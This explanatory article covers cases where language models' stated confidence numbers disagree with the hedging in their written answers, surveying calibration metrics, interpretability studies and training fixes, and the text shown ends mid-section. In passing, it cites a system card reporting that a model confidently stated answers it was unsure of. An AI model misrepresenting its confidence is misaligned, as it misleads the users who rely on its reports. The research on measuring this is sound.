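# When a language model's numeric ratings and its written reasoning disagree

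## What it means for a model's number and its words to disagree

People who use language models often ask for a number along with the text, such as a probability, a confidence from 0 to 100, or a rating from 1 to 5. The text around the number usually also indicates how sure the model is, and the two do not always agree. For example, when asked where a minor nineteenth-century painter was born, a model might answer, "I think it is probably Lyon, though I may be mixing it up," and end with "Confidence: 95." Someone who read only the sentence would look the painter up before relying on the answer, but a script that checked only the number and accepted everything above 90 would let it through.

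The 95 is the stated number, meaning whatever probability, confidence score or scale rating the model writes in its output. The written reasoning is all the text around that number. In the Lyon answer, it consists of two hedges ("I think" and "probably"), which weaken the claim, and a caveat about a possible mix-up. Written reasoning can also be much longer. Many models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before the final answer, and a judge model, which grades the output of other models or of people, writes a critique to go with its score. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, treat the number and the hedge as two ways to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. They add that people use these methods because many commercial models don't expose their internal signals, which leaves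 outsiders with only the text.

### Four kinds of disagreement

In the Lyon answer, the words are weaker than the number. This is a difference in level, and detecting it requires placing "I think it is probably" on the same scale as 95. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human confidence scores for hedging expressions and built a small converter from hedges to scores. If readers take the Lyon phrase to mean about 60, the gap is 35 points. The gap can also run the other way, as when a model writes without hedging that the painter was born in Lyon but gives a rating of 60. A gap of constant size is a minor problem, because a user who knows about it can subtract it.

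Subtracting a fixed amount from every number doesn't correct a difference in order. Suppose the same model answers a second question, on the length of a river, with no hedge and a confidence of 90. Lyon is the safer answer according to the numbers, but the river answer is safer according to the words. Someone with time to check only one of them would choose differently depending on which signal they followed. A number that never varies also can't rank answers, even if the words distinguish finely between them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an extreme case in which more than 98% of the confidence scores from Google's Gemma 4 31B on one multiple-choice benchmark were 100.

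Two measures of a model's confidence can rank its answers more similarly even as their values move further apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence numbers that 30 models stated with the probabilities the models computed for their own answers. In models with extra training to follow instructions, the stated numbers tracked the probabilities slightly better from item to item than in base models (an average correlation of 0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance). But they were also further from the probabilities in value (a distance of 0.271 against 0.241).

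A model's words contradict its number when the text gives a reason against that number, even without a common scale or a second answer. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models grade real high-school mathematics exams. One student, simplifying a trigonometric function, wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled this a "Major Error" in its critique but awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert had given 2.

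The critique also explains the 11, so this case is a little less clear than it looks. The judge gave full credit for parts it considered independent of the mistake and partial credit for later steps that followed sensibly from it. A reader can see how the critique leads to the score and still agree with the expert, who thought the error invalidated most of the later work. Whether a critique supports its score is therefore itself a judgement. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to make that judgement, based on the graded response, the grading criterion, the critique and the verdict. The share of verdicts that the model finds supported is the critique–verdict consistency. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a grade is correct. In *RealMath-Eval*, the judge praised another student's "completely correct solution" and gave it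 14 out of 14, while the expert gave it 9.

A caveat and a number can seem to conflict when they are about different things. If a question asks only for someone's birthplace and the model writes "Lyon, though I am not sure of the year. Confidence: 95," the doubt is about the year, while the 95 applies only to the birthplace. A caveat can also express doubt about what the question means. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". Only the second is about missing knowledge, so a scoring scheme that treats all hedges alike will mix the two up.

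The hardest version to recognise is a caveat about the number itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the model assigns a higher probability than its predecessors did to its own moral patienthood (being something whose interests count morally), and that it often notes that it cannot introspect reliably. These findings are compatible, just as someone can put the chance of rain at 30% and add that the barometer is old. The estimate is still 30%, and the caveat helps the listener judge how much weight to put on it. It would be a mistake to treat the caveat as a lower probability or to ignore it.

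### Five yardsticks for an epistemic state

The same system card mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". Calling the model unsure in these cases requires some measure of its uncertainty other than the wording of the answer. Such a measure would capture what is usually called the model's epistemic state, meaning whatever in the model corresponds to how well supported its answer is. Nobody can measure this state directly, so researchers use five stand-ins.

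Accuracy is the oldest of them and needs an answer key. A single answer, such as that the painter was born in Lyon, is either right or wrong, so accuracy can test a confidence of 95 only across many answers. Accuracy also measures fit with the world, which is different from fit with the model's internal state. Yona and colleagues base their argument on this distinction. A model that has learned a false birthplace may give it every time with every internal sign of certainty, and they count such an error as an honest mistake. A confidence of 95 in that answer would reflect the model's internal state correctly even though the answer is false.

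Sampling consistency asks how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, draw K further responses to the same question and let a judge model decide which of them contradict the original sentence:

confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting responses ÷ K)

If four of ten further responses name another city, the Lyon sentence scores 0.6. This method works on any model that takes questions and, unlike accuracy, gives a value for each sentence. But the false birthplace the model learned would score close to 1, and the result depends on how well the judge detects contradictions.

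Researchers with access to the model's output distribution don't need to ask the same question repeatedly. They can use token-probability confidence, the probability that this distribution assigns to the chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 models this way. For multiple-choice tasks, they rescale the raw scores for the option tokens to sum to one and take the selected option's share. Free-form answers are harder to measure because different strings, such as "Lyon" and "in the city of Lyon", can have the same meaning. For these, they sample several responses, group them by meaning and compute how widely the probability spreads over the groups, a measure called semantic entropy. They warn that neither quantity should be treated as the true uncertainty, because token probabilities are often miscalibrated. The correlation with stated numbers is also weak, averaging 0.135 at the item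 level.

A probe is a simple classifier, or a direction, that researchers fit to a model's internal activations to read out some property. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides evidence that these activations contain information about confidence. In an experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the researchers corrupted the answer tokens and then restored activations at one position at a time. Restoring a position just after the answer brought back part of the original confidence report, while restoring the next position brought back almost nothing. This is consistent with the model storing information about confidence once the answer is there and retrieving it later.

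The labels used to train a probe determine what it finds. In the activations that follow the answer, Kumaran found two directions roughly at right angles, one related to whether the answer was correct and the other to whether the model would later stand by it. A researcher who fitted only one of them might well call it "the" confidence of the model. Yona and colleagues also cite several studies in which probes for truth generalised poorly to new material.

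The remaining yardstick is later behaviour, meaning whether the model stands by its answer or withdraws it when the answer has consequences. Kumaran tests this with a design borrowed from experiments on confidence in rodents and primates. The model first answers a question and reports its confidence, without being told what comes next. It then sees its own answer again and chooses between committing, in which case a fictitious user receives the answer, and abstaining, in which case the user gets "I don't know". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a related experiment on four models, in which the option with the highest initial confidence was more likely to remain the highest when the model went on to answer than when it abstained. The paper concludes that early confidence is a stable indicator of later behaviour, but that the model revises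 it more before abstaining. Behaviour is an imperfect yardstick too, because a model may commit out of a trained habit of being helpful.

None of the five yardsticks is the epistemic state itself, and the choice among them can determine the result. Kumaran tested stated numbers and token probabilities against two of them on the same answers. The stated numbers predicted the model's later choice to commit or abstain much better than they predicted correctness, with a median gap of 0.20 on the AUROC scale explained below. For token probabilities, the median gap was 0.018. The same stated number can therefore look like a poor guide to whether an answer is correct but quite a good guide to whether the model will commit to it.

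### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Two of the four kinds of disagreement, level and order, have standard measures, which researchers mostly apply with accuracy as the yardstick.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Among all answers with a confidence of 80%, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the departures from this into one figure. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence (Wang and Zhang use ten groups), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

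ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy over groups of answers, with zero being a perfect score. A model can score well even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors because it is the same for every answer.

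AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the constant confidence of 0.6 gives this value. Since AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged.

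This invented example uses both measures. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. Each answer has a stated confidence number and a confidence level that someone has judged from the hedges. Both rows list the same answers in the same order.

| | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 95, 95, 95, 95, 90, 90 | 95, 95, 90, 90 | 93 |
| Level read from the hedges | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.73 |

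The first difference between the numbers and the hedges is their overall level. The numbers average 0.93, while accuracy is 0.60. Of the six answers rated 95, four are right (0.67), a gap of 0.28. Of the four rated 90, two are right, a gap of 0.40. Weighting these gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.33. The hedges average 0.73, which is still too high but much closer to the accuracy. Four of the five answers at 0.9 are right, as are two of the four at 0.6, while the single answer at 0.4 is wrong. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the ECE is 0.13.

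To check the order, we can compare each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. By the stated numbers, each of the four right answers at 95 ranks above the two wrong answers at 90 and ties with the two at 95, for 8 wins and 8 ties. Each of the two right answers at 90 ranks below the two wrong answers at 95 and ties with the two at 90, for 4 losses and 4 ties. By the hedges, each of the four right answers at 0.9 ranks above three wrong answers and ties with one. Each of the two right answers at 0.6 ranks above one wrong answer, ties with two and ranks below one.

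| | Right answer higher | Tie | Wrong answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 8 | 12 | 4 | (8 + 6) ÷ 24 = 0.58 |
| Level read from the hedges | 14 | 8 | 2 | (14 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.75 |

The whole improvement comes from two wrong answers. One has a 95, but its hedge translates to only 0.6, much like the Lyon answer, so it drops out of the top group. The other has a 90, as do three more answers, but its hedge puts it alone at the bottom. Shifting every number by the same amount could not reorder the answers this way. Subtracting 33 points from each would bring the average to exactly 60 and lower the ECE to about 0.06, better than that of the hedges, but the AUROC would stay at 0.58.

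Results from Yona and colleagues help show how much the difference between an AUROC of 0.58 and one of 0.75 matters. They report that published confidence signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. At 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28% of them.

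Hedges do better in the invented example, but they may not in real data. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, averaged over three open-ended question sets and four models, hedges did slightly worse than a single number stated after step-by-step reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.72 and an ECE of 0.25 against 0.23. The score a hedge receives also depends partly on the reader. If another reader took the phrases scored at 0.6 to mean 0.8, the ECE of the hedges in the invented example would rise from 0.13 to 0.21. Their AUROC would still be 0.75, because the answers would stay in the same order.

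## How a model produces a confidence number

A language model writes its confidence number like all its text, one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit). When the text so far ends in "Confidence:", the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, often the most probable one. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the choice depends on how good the answer is. It could depend entirely on which numbers tend to follow the word "confidence" in the training text, and researchers have to look at the model's activations to rule that out.

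### An assessment stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, the Google DeepMind study that corrupted and restored activations in Gemma 3 27B, tests when the model assesses its answer. The model might do this only when asked for a number, by looking back at the question and the answer, or it might do it around the time it produces the answer and look up the result later.

The researchers used the layout of the prompt to tell these possibilities apart. The prompt shows the model a trivia question and the answer it gave earlier, followed by a line break. It then asks for one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ends with "Confidence:". In models of this type, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating, so any assessment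 of the answer found there must have formed without that request.

They looked for such an assessment by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They derived the direction by comparing answers with high and low stated confidence. Steering towards high confidence at the line break raised the confidence the model then stated, and steering towards low confidence reduced it. The model processes text in 62 successive layers, and the effect peaked in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but mostly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the position right after the line break had no effect. The patching experiment gave the same order, since restoring the line break helped most at layer 25 and restoring the colon helped only after layer 30.

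The activations at the line break seem to carry an assessment of the answer, not just its content. When the researchers took these activations from a question on which the model had low confidence and inserted them into one on which it had high confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect.

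Attention lets one position take in information from earlier positions, so blocking it shows which route the information follows. This test used a shortened prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and the answer changed the digit in about 10% of trials, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of trials, mainly in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed it in about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. So the information seems to travel from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon.

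The digit stayed the same in most trials even with the line break blocked, and the researchers describe the stored assessment as the main route rather than the only one. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon from the line break had no effect. The researchers suspect that the hundred or more tokens of instructions between the two give the information other routes.

The stored assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the position just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the first answer token, had no effect. The researchers compare this to second-order theories of human confidence, in which people evaluate a decision using information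 beyond what led them to it. Such a system can detect an error after making it, unlike one that only reads off the strength of the original decision.

In this model, the stated confidence was a slightly worse guide to correctness than the token probabilities. The average log-probability of the answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for the stated confidence classes. Much of the additional information in the stated confidence must therefore be about something other than correctness.

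The line break also had this special role with a 0–100 scale, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in two other models, the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral Small, the reasoning trace also carried information about confidence, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect. This result does not show how much the number depends on the content of the trace.

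### Circuits that push the number up

Gemma's stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two small models that were far worse calibrated. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters, had ECEs of 0.49 and 0.57 on PopQA, a large set of short factual questions. The study aimed to identify which components inflate a model's stated confidence when its answer is wrong.

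For this, they needed a measure that responds to small internal changes, which the written number doesn't. They took the logits at the point where the model is about to write its confidence and computed:

lean = average logit of six high numbers (70 to 99) − average logit of six low numbers (0 to 30)

Zhao and colleagues then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's confidence rose in some cases, as it should, but fell sharply in others. They used the cases with a sharp fall to search for the circuit, meaning the small set of components and connections, that had kept confidence in the wrong answer high.

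The circuit contains only about 3,000 of the 527,743 possible connections between Qwen's components. Keeping only those connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the lean towards high numbers. The most important components are in the middle and late layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on two other question sets, which suggests that the lean is a general tendency of the model rather than specific to one kind of question.

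Weakening the ten main components made the numbers much better calibrated. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama, with smaller gains on multiple-choice questions. But Zhao and colleagues evaluated the intervention with ECE and the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome), so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from lowering the numbers overall, which would leave the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated numbers to accuracy on labelled examples, is a simpler practical alternative. It brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008 without changing the model's activations.

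The more interesting result, I think it is fair to say for anyone comparing numbers with words, comes from a control experiment.

The model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. Zhao and colleagues replaced "architect" with "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Averaged over many such questions, these four kinds of replacement reduced the lean towards high numbers by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 points respectively. Substituting another wrong answer reduced confidence about as much as substituting the correct one. In these cases, the circuit responds to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated numbers are better predictors of whether a model will stand by an answer than of whether the answer is right.

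Something in these models may still respond to the truth, because the control used only questions on which the true answer had lowered confidence. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on questions where the true answer had raised confidence, they found a different circuit, with none of the same components in its top ten.

### A few high values

Even a good internal assessment is of little use to a reader if the model writes 95 almost every time. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on the usual 0–100 scale. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those.

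High accuracy can't explain this, and the numerals themselves seem to be part of the cause. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the responses were still multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the integers on the scale are. When they used a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the models' ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. Dai and Wang attribute the preference to how often round numbers occur in training text. That is plausible, but they measured the models' token probabilities, not the training text.

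Coarse confidence ratings can still rank answers. The six models had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 because their rarer, lower ratings tended to go with wrong answers. Smaller models' ratings are less useful for ranking. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 87% to 97% of ratings were at the ceiling, so the entire ranking depended on the few below it, and AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

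Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared numbers and words on the same material. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 short stories whose clues don't settle the question. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not the white one, and the question is whether it's in the blue one. When the model completed a sentence in words, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the stories. It did so in 27% when "I don't know" was an option, and on a scale from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80%.

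They also identified 20 internal features that push the model towards words like "might" and "could". Amplifying these features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words and 30 of the 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only one of the 241 errors in numbers, because the model was already giving the digit 5 an average probability of 0.95.

Those fives are somewhat ambiguous, however. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to the yes/no question, but the model had to write the number without first giving an answer. A 5 might in principle mean that the model was certain the clues were insufficient. The experiment also tested only one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

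### The number as a lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues found a weak item-level correlation of 0.135 between stated numbers and token probabilities on eight classification tasks, where the models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Two further tasks had free-form answers.

The two signals look much more closely related in averages than in individual items, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the item-level figure. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal for every combination of model, task and prompt, the two correlated at 0.48. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on both signals than base models. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models.

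Instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models. Measured against accuracy, their stated confidence had an average expected calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while the instruction-tuned models saw only a description of the format. Zhang and colleagues found that example scores influence the numbers a model gives.

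In another test, researchers placed criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its association with the token probabilities. Telling the model to base its rating on the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues describe the stated number as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to the user. If a model writes 9 whether its internal confidence is 0.70, 0.85 or 0.97, a reader who sees only the 9s can't rank the three answers by confidence. Their regression analysis supports this reading, since models and prompts with more varied ratings had higher correlations with the token probabilities. But the more varied ratings were also further from those probabilities in value, so spreading ratings out can preserve the order of the answers while leaving the ratings too high or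 too low.

In the experiments on Gemma, the stored assessment contained a good deal of information that the token probabilities didn't. This complicates the channel metaphor, which suggests a single internal confidence that the number expresses poorly. The correlation of 0.135 probably reflects both detail lost when the model states its confidence as a number and a difference between the two things being compared. The ECE results avoid this problem because they don't depend on token probabilities.

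Confidence ratings can be useful even when they lose information. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 responses to each question and chose the final answer by vote. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when they weighted each vote by one of three verbal confidence levels, and to 78.3% when they weighted it by a confidence score from 0 to 10.

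All 30 models in the main comparison come from the open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, because the method requires access to token probabilities. None is among the newest or strongest models, and the comparison used at most 200 questions per task. The gaps may well be larger or smaller in current commercial systems.

### Training a model to use more of the scale

If the model contains better information than its ratings convey, training might bring the ratings closer to that information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the model in the DeepMind study. Before training, 97.7% of its confidence ratings were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.554, close to guessing. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.837.

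Cacioli aimed to teach the model to state in one attempt what repeated sampling would show. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This target measures repeated success rather than sampling consistency as defined earlier, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 5%. Cacioli then trained the model on examples that paired its most common answer to each question with the target for that question.

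Cacioli had registered the plan in advance, including the results that would end the project. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was correct. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all of those with low confidence targets. Training on the rest taught the model to write 95 as its confidence. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, which met the registered criteria for ending the project.

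Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for a measure based on the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone can't explain the gain.

The rescued model still gave almost all of its 1,000 test answers one of two ratings, with 494 at 5% and 498 at 95%. Answers rated 5% were right 22% of the time and those rated 95% were right 77% of the time, so both ratings were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. The training targets had been nearly as polarised, because the model had got 85% of the training questions either right every time or wrong every time. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the ratings. The result is promising but needs replication,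 because it comes from one model and one training run, with a change made after the fact.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model generates responses and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. One common reward for a response is:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

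Correctness is 1 or 0. A wrong answer receives a reward of about −0.90 if the stated confidence is 0.95, and −0.04 if it is 0.20. The reward therefore favors low confidence in wrong answers, but the model can learn only from the numbers it writes. In the three reasoning models that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5 before this training. They prove, for a simplified model, that the push towards or away from each number is proportional to how often the model writes it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve.

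Their remedy is to widen the model's range of confidence numbers before reinforcement learning. They fine-tune the model on examples whose target is the average of the success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular response, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of 50 attempts at a question succeed, a right response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one a target of 0.3. They use equal numbers of examples for every target value, including the low values that Cacioli's filter had removed. Starting reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model improved both calibration and ranking for all five methods they tested.

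### Reading the probability of every digit

Some of the lost detail is recoverable without any training. When a model writes 95, it has also given probabilities to numbers it didn't write. Suppose that only three values are in play, and that the model has just given two answers, A and B:

| Possible number | Probability after answer A | Probability after answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
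| 85 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Most probable number | 95 | 95 |
| Weighted average | 93.5 | 88.5 |

A model that always writes the most probable number gives both answers 95. The average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is higher for A (85.5 + 6.8 + 1.2 = 93.5) than for B (57 + 25.5 + 6 = 88.5).

This is straightforward if each number is a single token. *ConfTuner* (2025), a training method, takes the logits of the tokens from 0 to 100 and rescales them into probabilities that sum to one. Many models write 95 as two tokens, however, a 9 and then a 5. For these, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, average over each digit separately:

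confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

The result is approximate because the units digit depends on the tens digit, and the model's output includes probabilities only for the units digit that follows the 9 it wrote. For answer B, the average tens digit is 8.4 and the units digit after a 9 is always 5, so the formula gives 84 + 5 = 89 instead of the exact 88.5. The error is usually small because the tens digit accounts for most of the value.

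Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method on four classification datasets. On one of them, a set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were 95. Weighting the digits produced 630 different values, which allowed a finer choice of threshold. To get 98% accuracy on the sentences they kept, users had to discard 39.7% of the full set with the written numbers but only 28.1% with the weighted ones.

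The extra detail improved ranking only slightly. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The additional values mostly break ties, and they can't correct a model that puts nearly all its probability on high numbers.

Someone with access to the token probabilities can see changes that the written number doesn't show. When Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified the uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B, the weighted average of its ratings fell steadily, even though the model still wrote 5 in almost every case.

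## How hedges are read as confidence levels, and what they track

Comparing a hedge such as "I think it is probably Lyon" with a stated number requires converting the hedge to a number. The conversion can be wrong even when the model's words fit its confidence perfectly, so a measured gap between words and numbers includes any conversion error as well as any difference in confidence.

### Scoring a sentence for decisiveness

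Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the procedure that most later work follows. Because one response can contain both firm and hedged claims, a judge model splits it into claims and scores each for decisiveness from 0 to 1. The score is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. The procedure then compares this score with a measure of the model's confidence in the same claim. Yona et al. used sampling consistency, based on 20 further answers to each question.

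The comparison gives one figure per response:

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "The painter studied in Paris. I think he was born in Lyon." The first claim has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1, and the judge might give the second 0.6. If 6 of the 20 further answers contradict Paris and 10 contradict Lyon, the confidence values are 0.7 and 0.5. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2, so the faithfulness is 0.8. A gap of a given size lowers the score equally whether the model hedged too much or too little.

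Decisiveness is defined by what a reader would think, so the judge model has to score answers much as human readers would. In the 2024 study, the researchers inserted hedges into 100 answers and found that the judge's scores broadly agreed with a survey of how people read those phrases. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check with 300 answers and found that the original scoring set-up correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21. After trying several judges and prompts, the researchers reached a correlation of 0.67, and 0.68 on a separate set of 800 texts of varying length.

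A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the scores unexplained. Scoring confidence seems easier to automate. Yona and colleagues labeled which answers contradict each other, and the confidence scores based on their labels correlated at 0.97 with those based on the judge's decisions.

### Averaging over confidence levels

Averaging faithfulness over all answers would favor models tested on easy questions. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which may well be 0.9 on an easy set. To remove this advantage, the 2024 study calculates the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG) by sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence, averaging the faithfulness within each bin and giving every bin equal weight.

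A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, so its cMFG is 0.5. The 2024 paper and its follow-ups treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

This reading is too generous to scores above 0.5. The formula also gives a score for a model that hedges every answer by the same amount, whatever its confidence:

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
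|---|---|
| 1.0 (never hedges) | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

In all five rows, the wording is unrelated to confidence. A model that put "I think" in front of everything could score around 0.7, because a middling level of decisiveness is never very far from the model's confidence. A cMFG above 0.5 is therefore evidence that the model hedges, but showing that it hedges in the right places also requires the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

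None of the five models in the 2024 study, which ranged from Gemini Nano to GPT-4, hedged when asked a plain question, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge if uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the PopQA question set. But decisiveness and confidence were still only weakly correlated, because the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and firmly stated others that they gave inconsistently.

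Liu and colleagues extended the measurement to 16 models and ten datasets. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several prompts for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, and the exact wording of the instruction made little difference. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

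They then tested whether methods designed to make confidence match accuracy would also make hedges match confidence. Two of the three methods seemed to do the opposite, with scores falling from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The lowest scores are hard to interpret because, for answers with one claim each, even wording exactly opposite to the model's confidence would score at least 0.2 if every bin contained answers. Their correlations support the safer conclusion that fit with accuracy and fit with the model's own consistency are largely separate properties.

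MetaFaith also proposes a remedy of the same name, a system prompt that describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On PopQA, the prompt raised the cMFG scores of four models from between 0.51 and 0.60 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and human annotators preferred its answers to those from a simple hedging instruction 83% of the time. A version that only encouraged hedging, without the description of self-awareness, scored between 0.60 and 0.69. GPT-4o Mini went from 0.57 to about 0.69 with the hedging examples alone and to 0.75 with the full prompt. Much of the gain therefore came from more hedging, which can raise cMFG even if the model has no better sense of when to hedge.

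In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues report scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models and conclude that expressed uncertainty is only weakly aligned with confidence. They give this range as a summary, without new measurements. The models in the two studies above are several generations old. Uniform hedging could produce any score in the range.

### What "likely" means to people and to models

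Every score so far depends on how the hedges are read. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research on human readers, reports that each person interprets hedges fairly consistently, but interpretations differ a good deal between people. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, another at least 75%. Their interpretations also depend on context, such as how common they think the event is in general.

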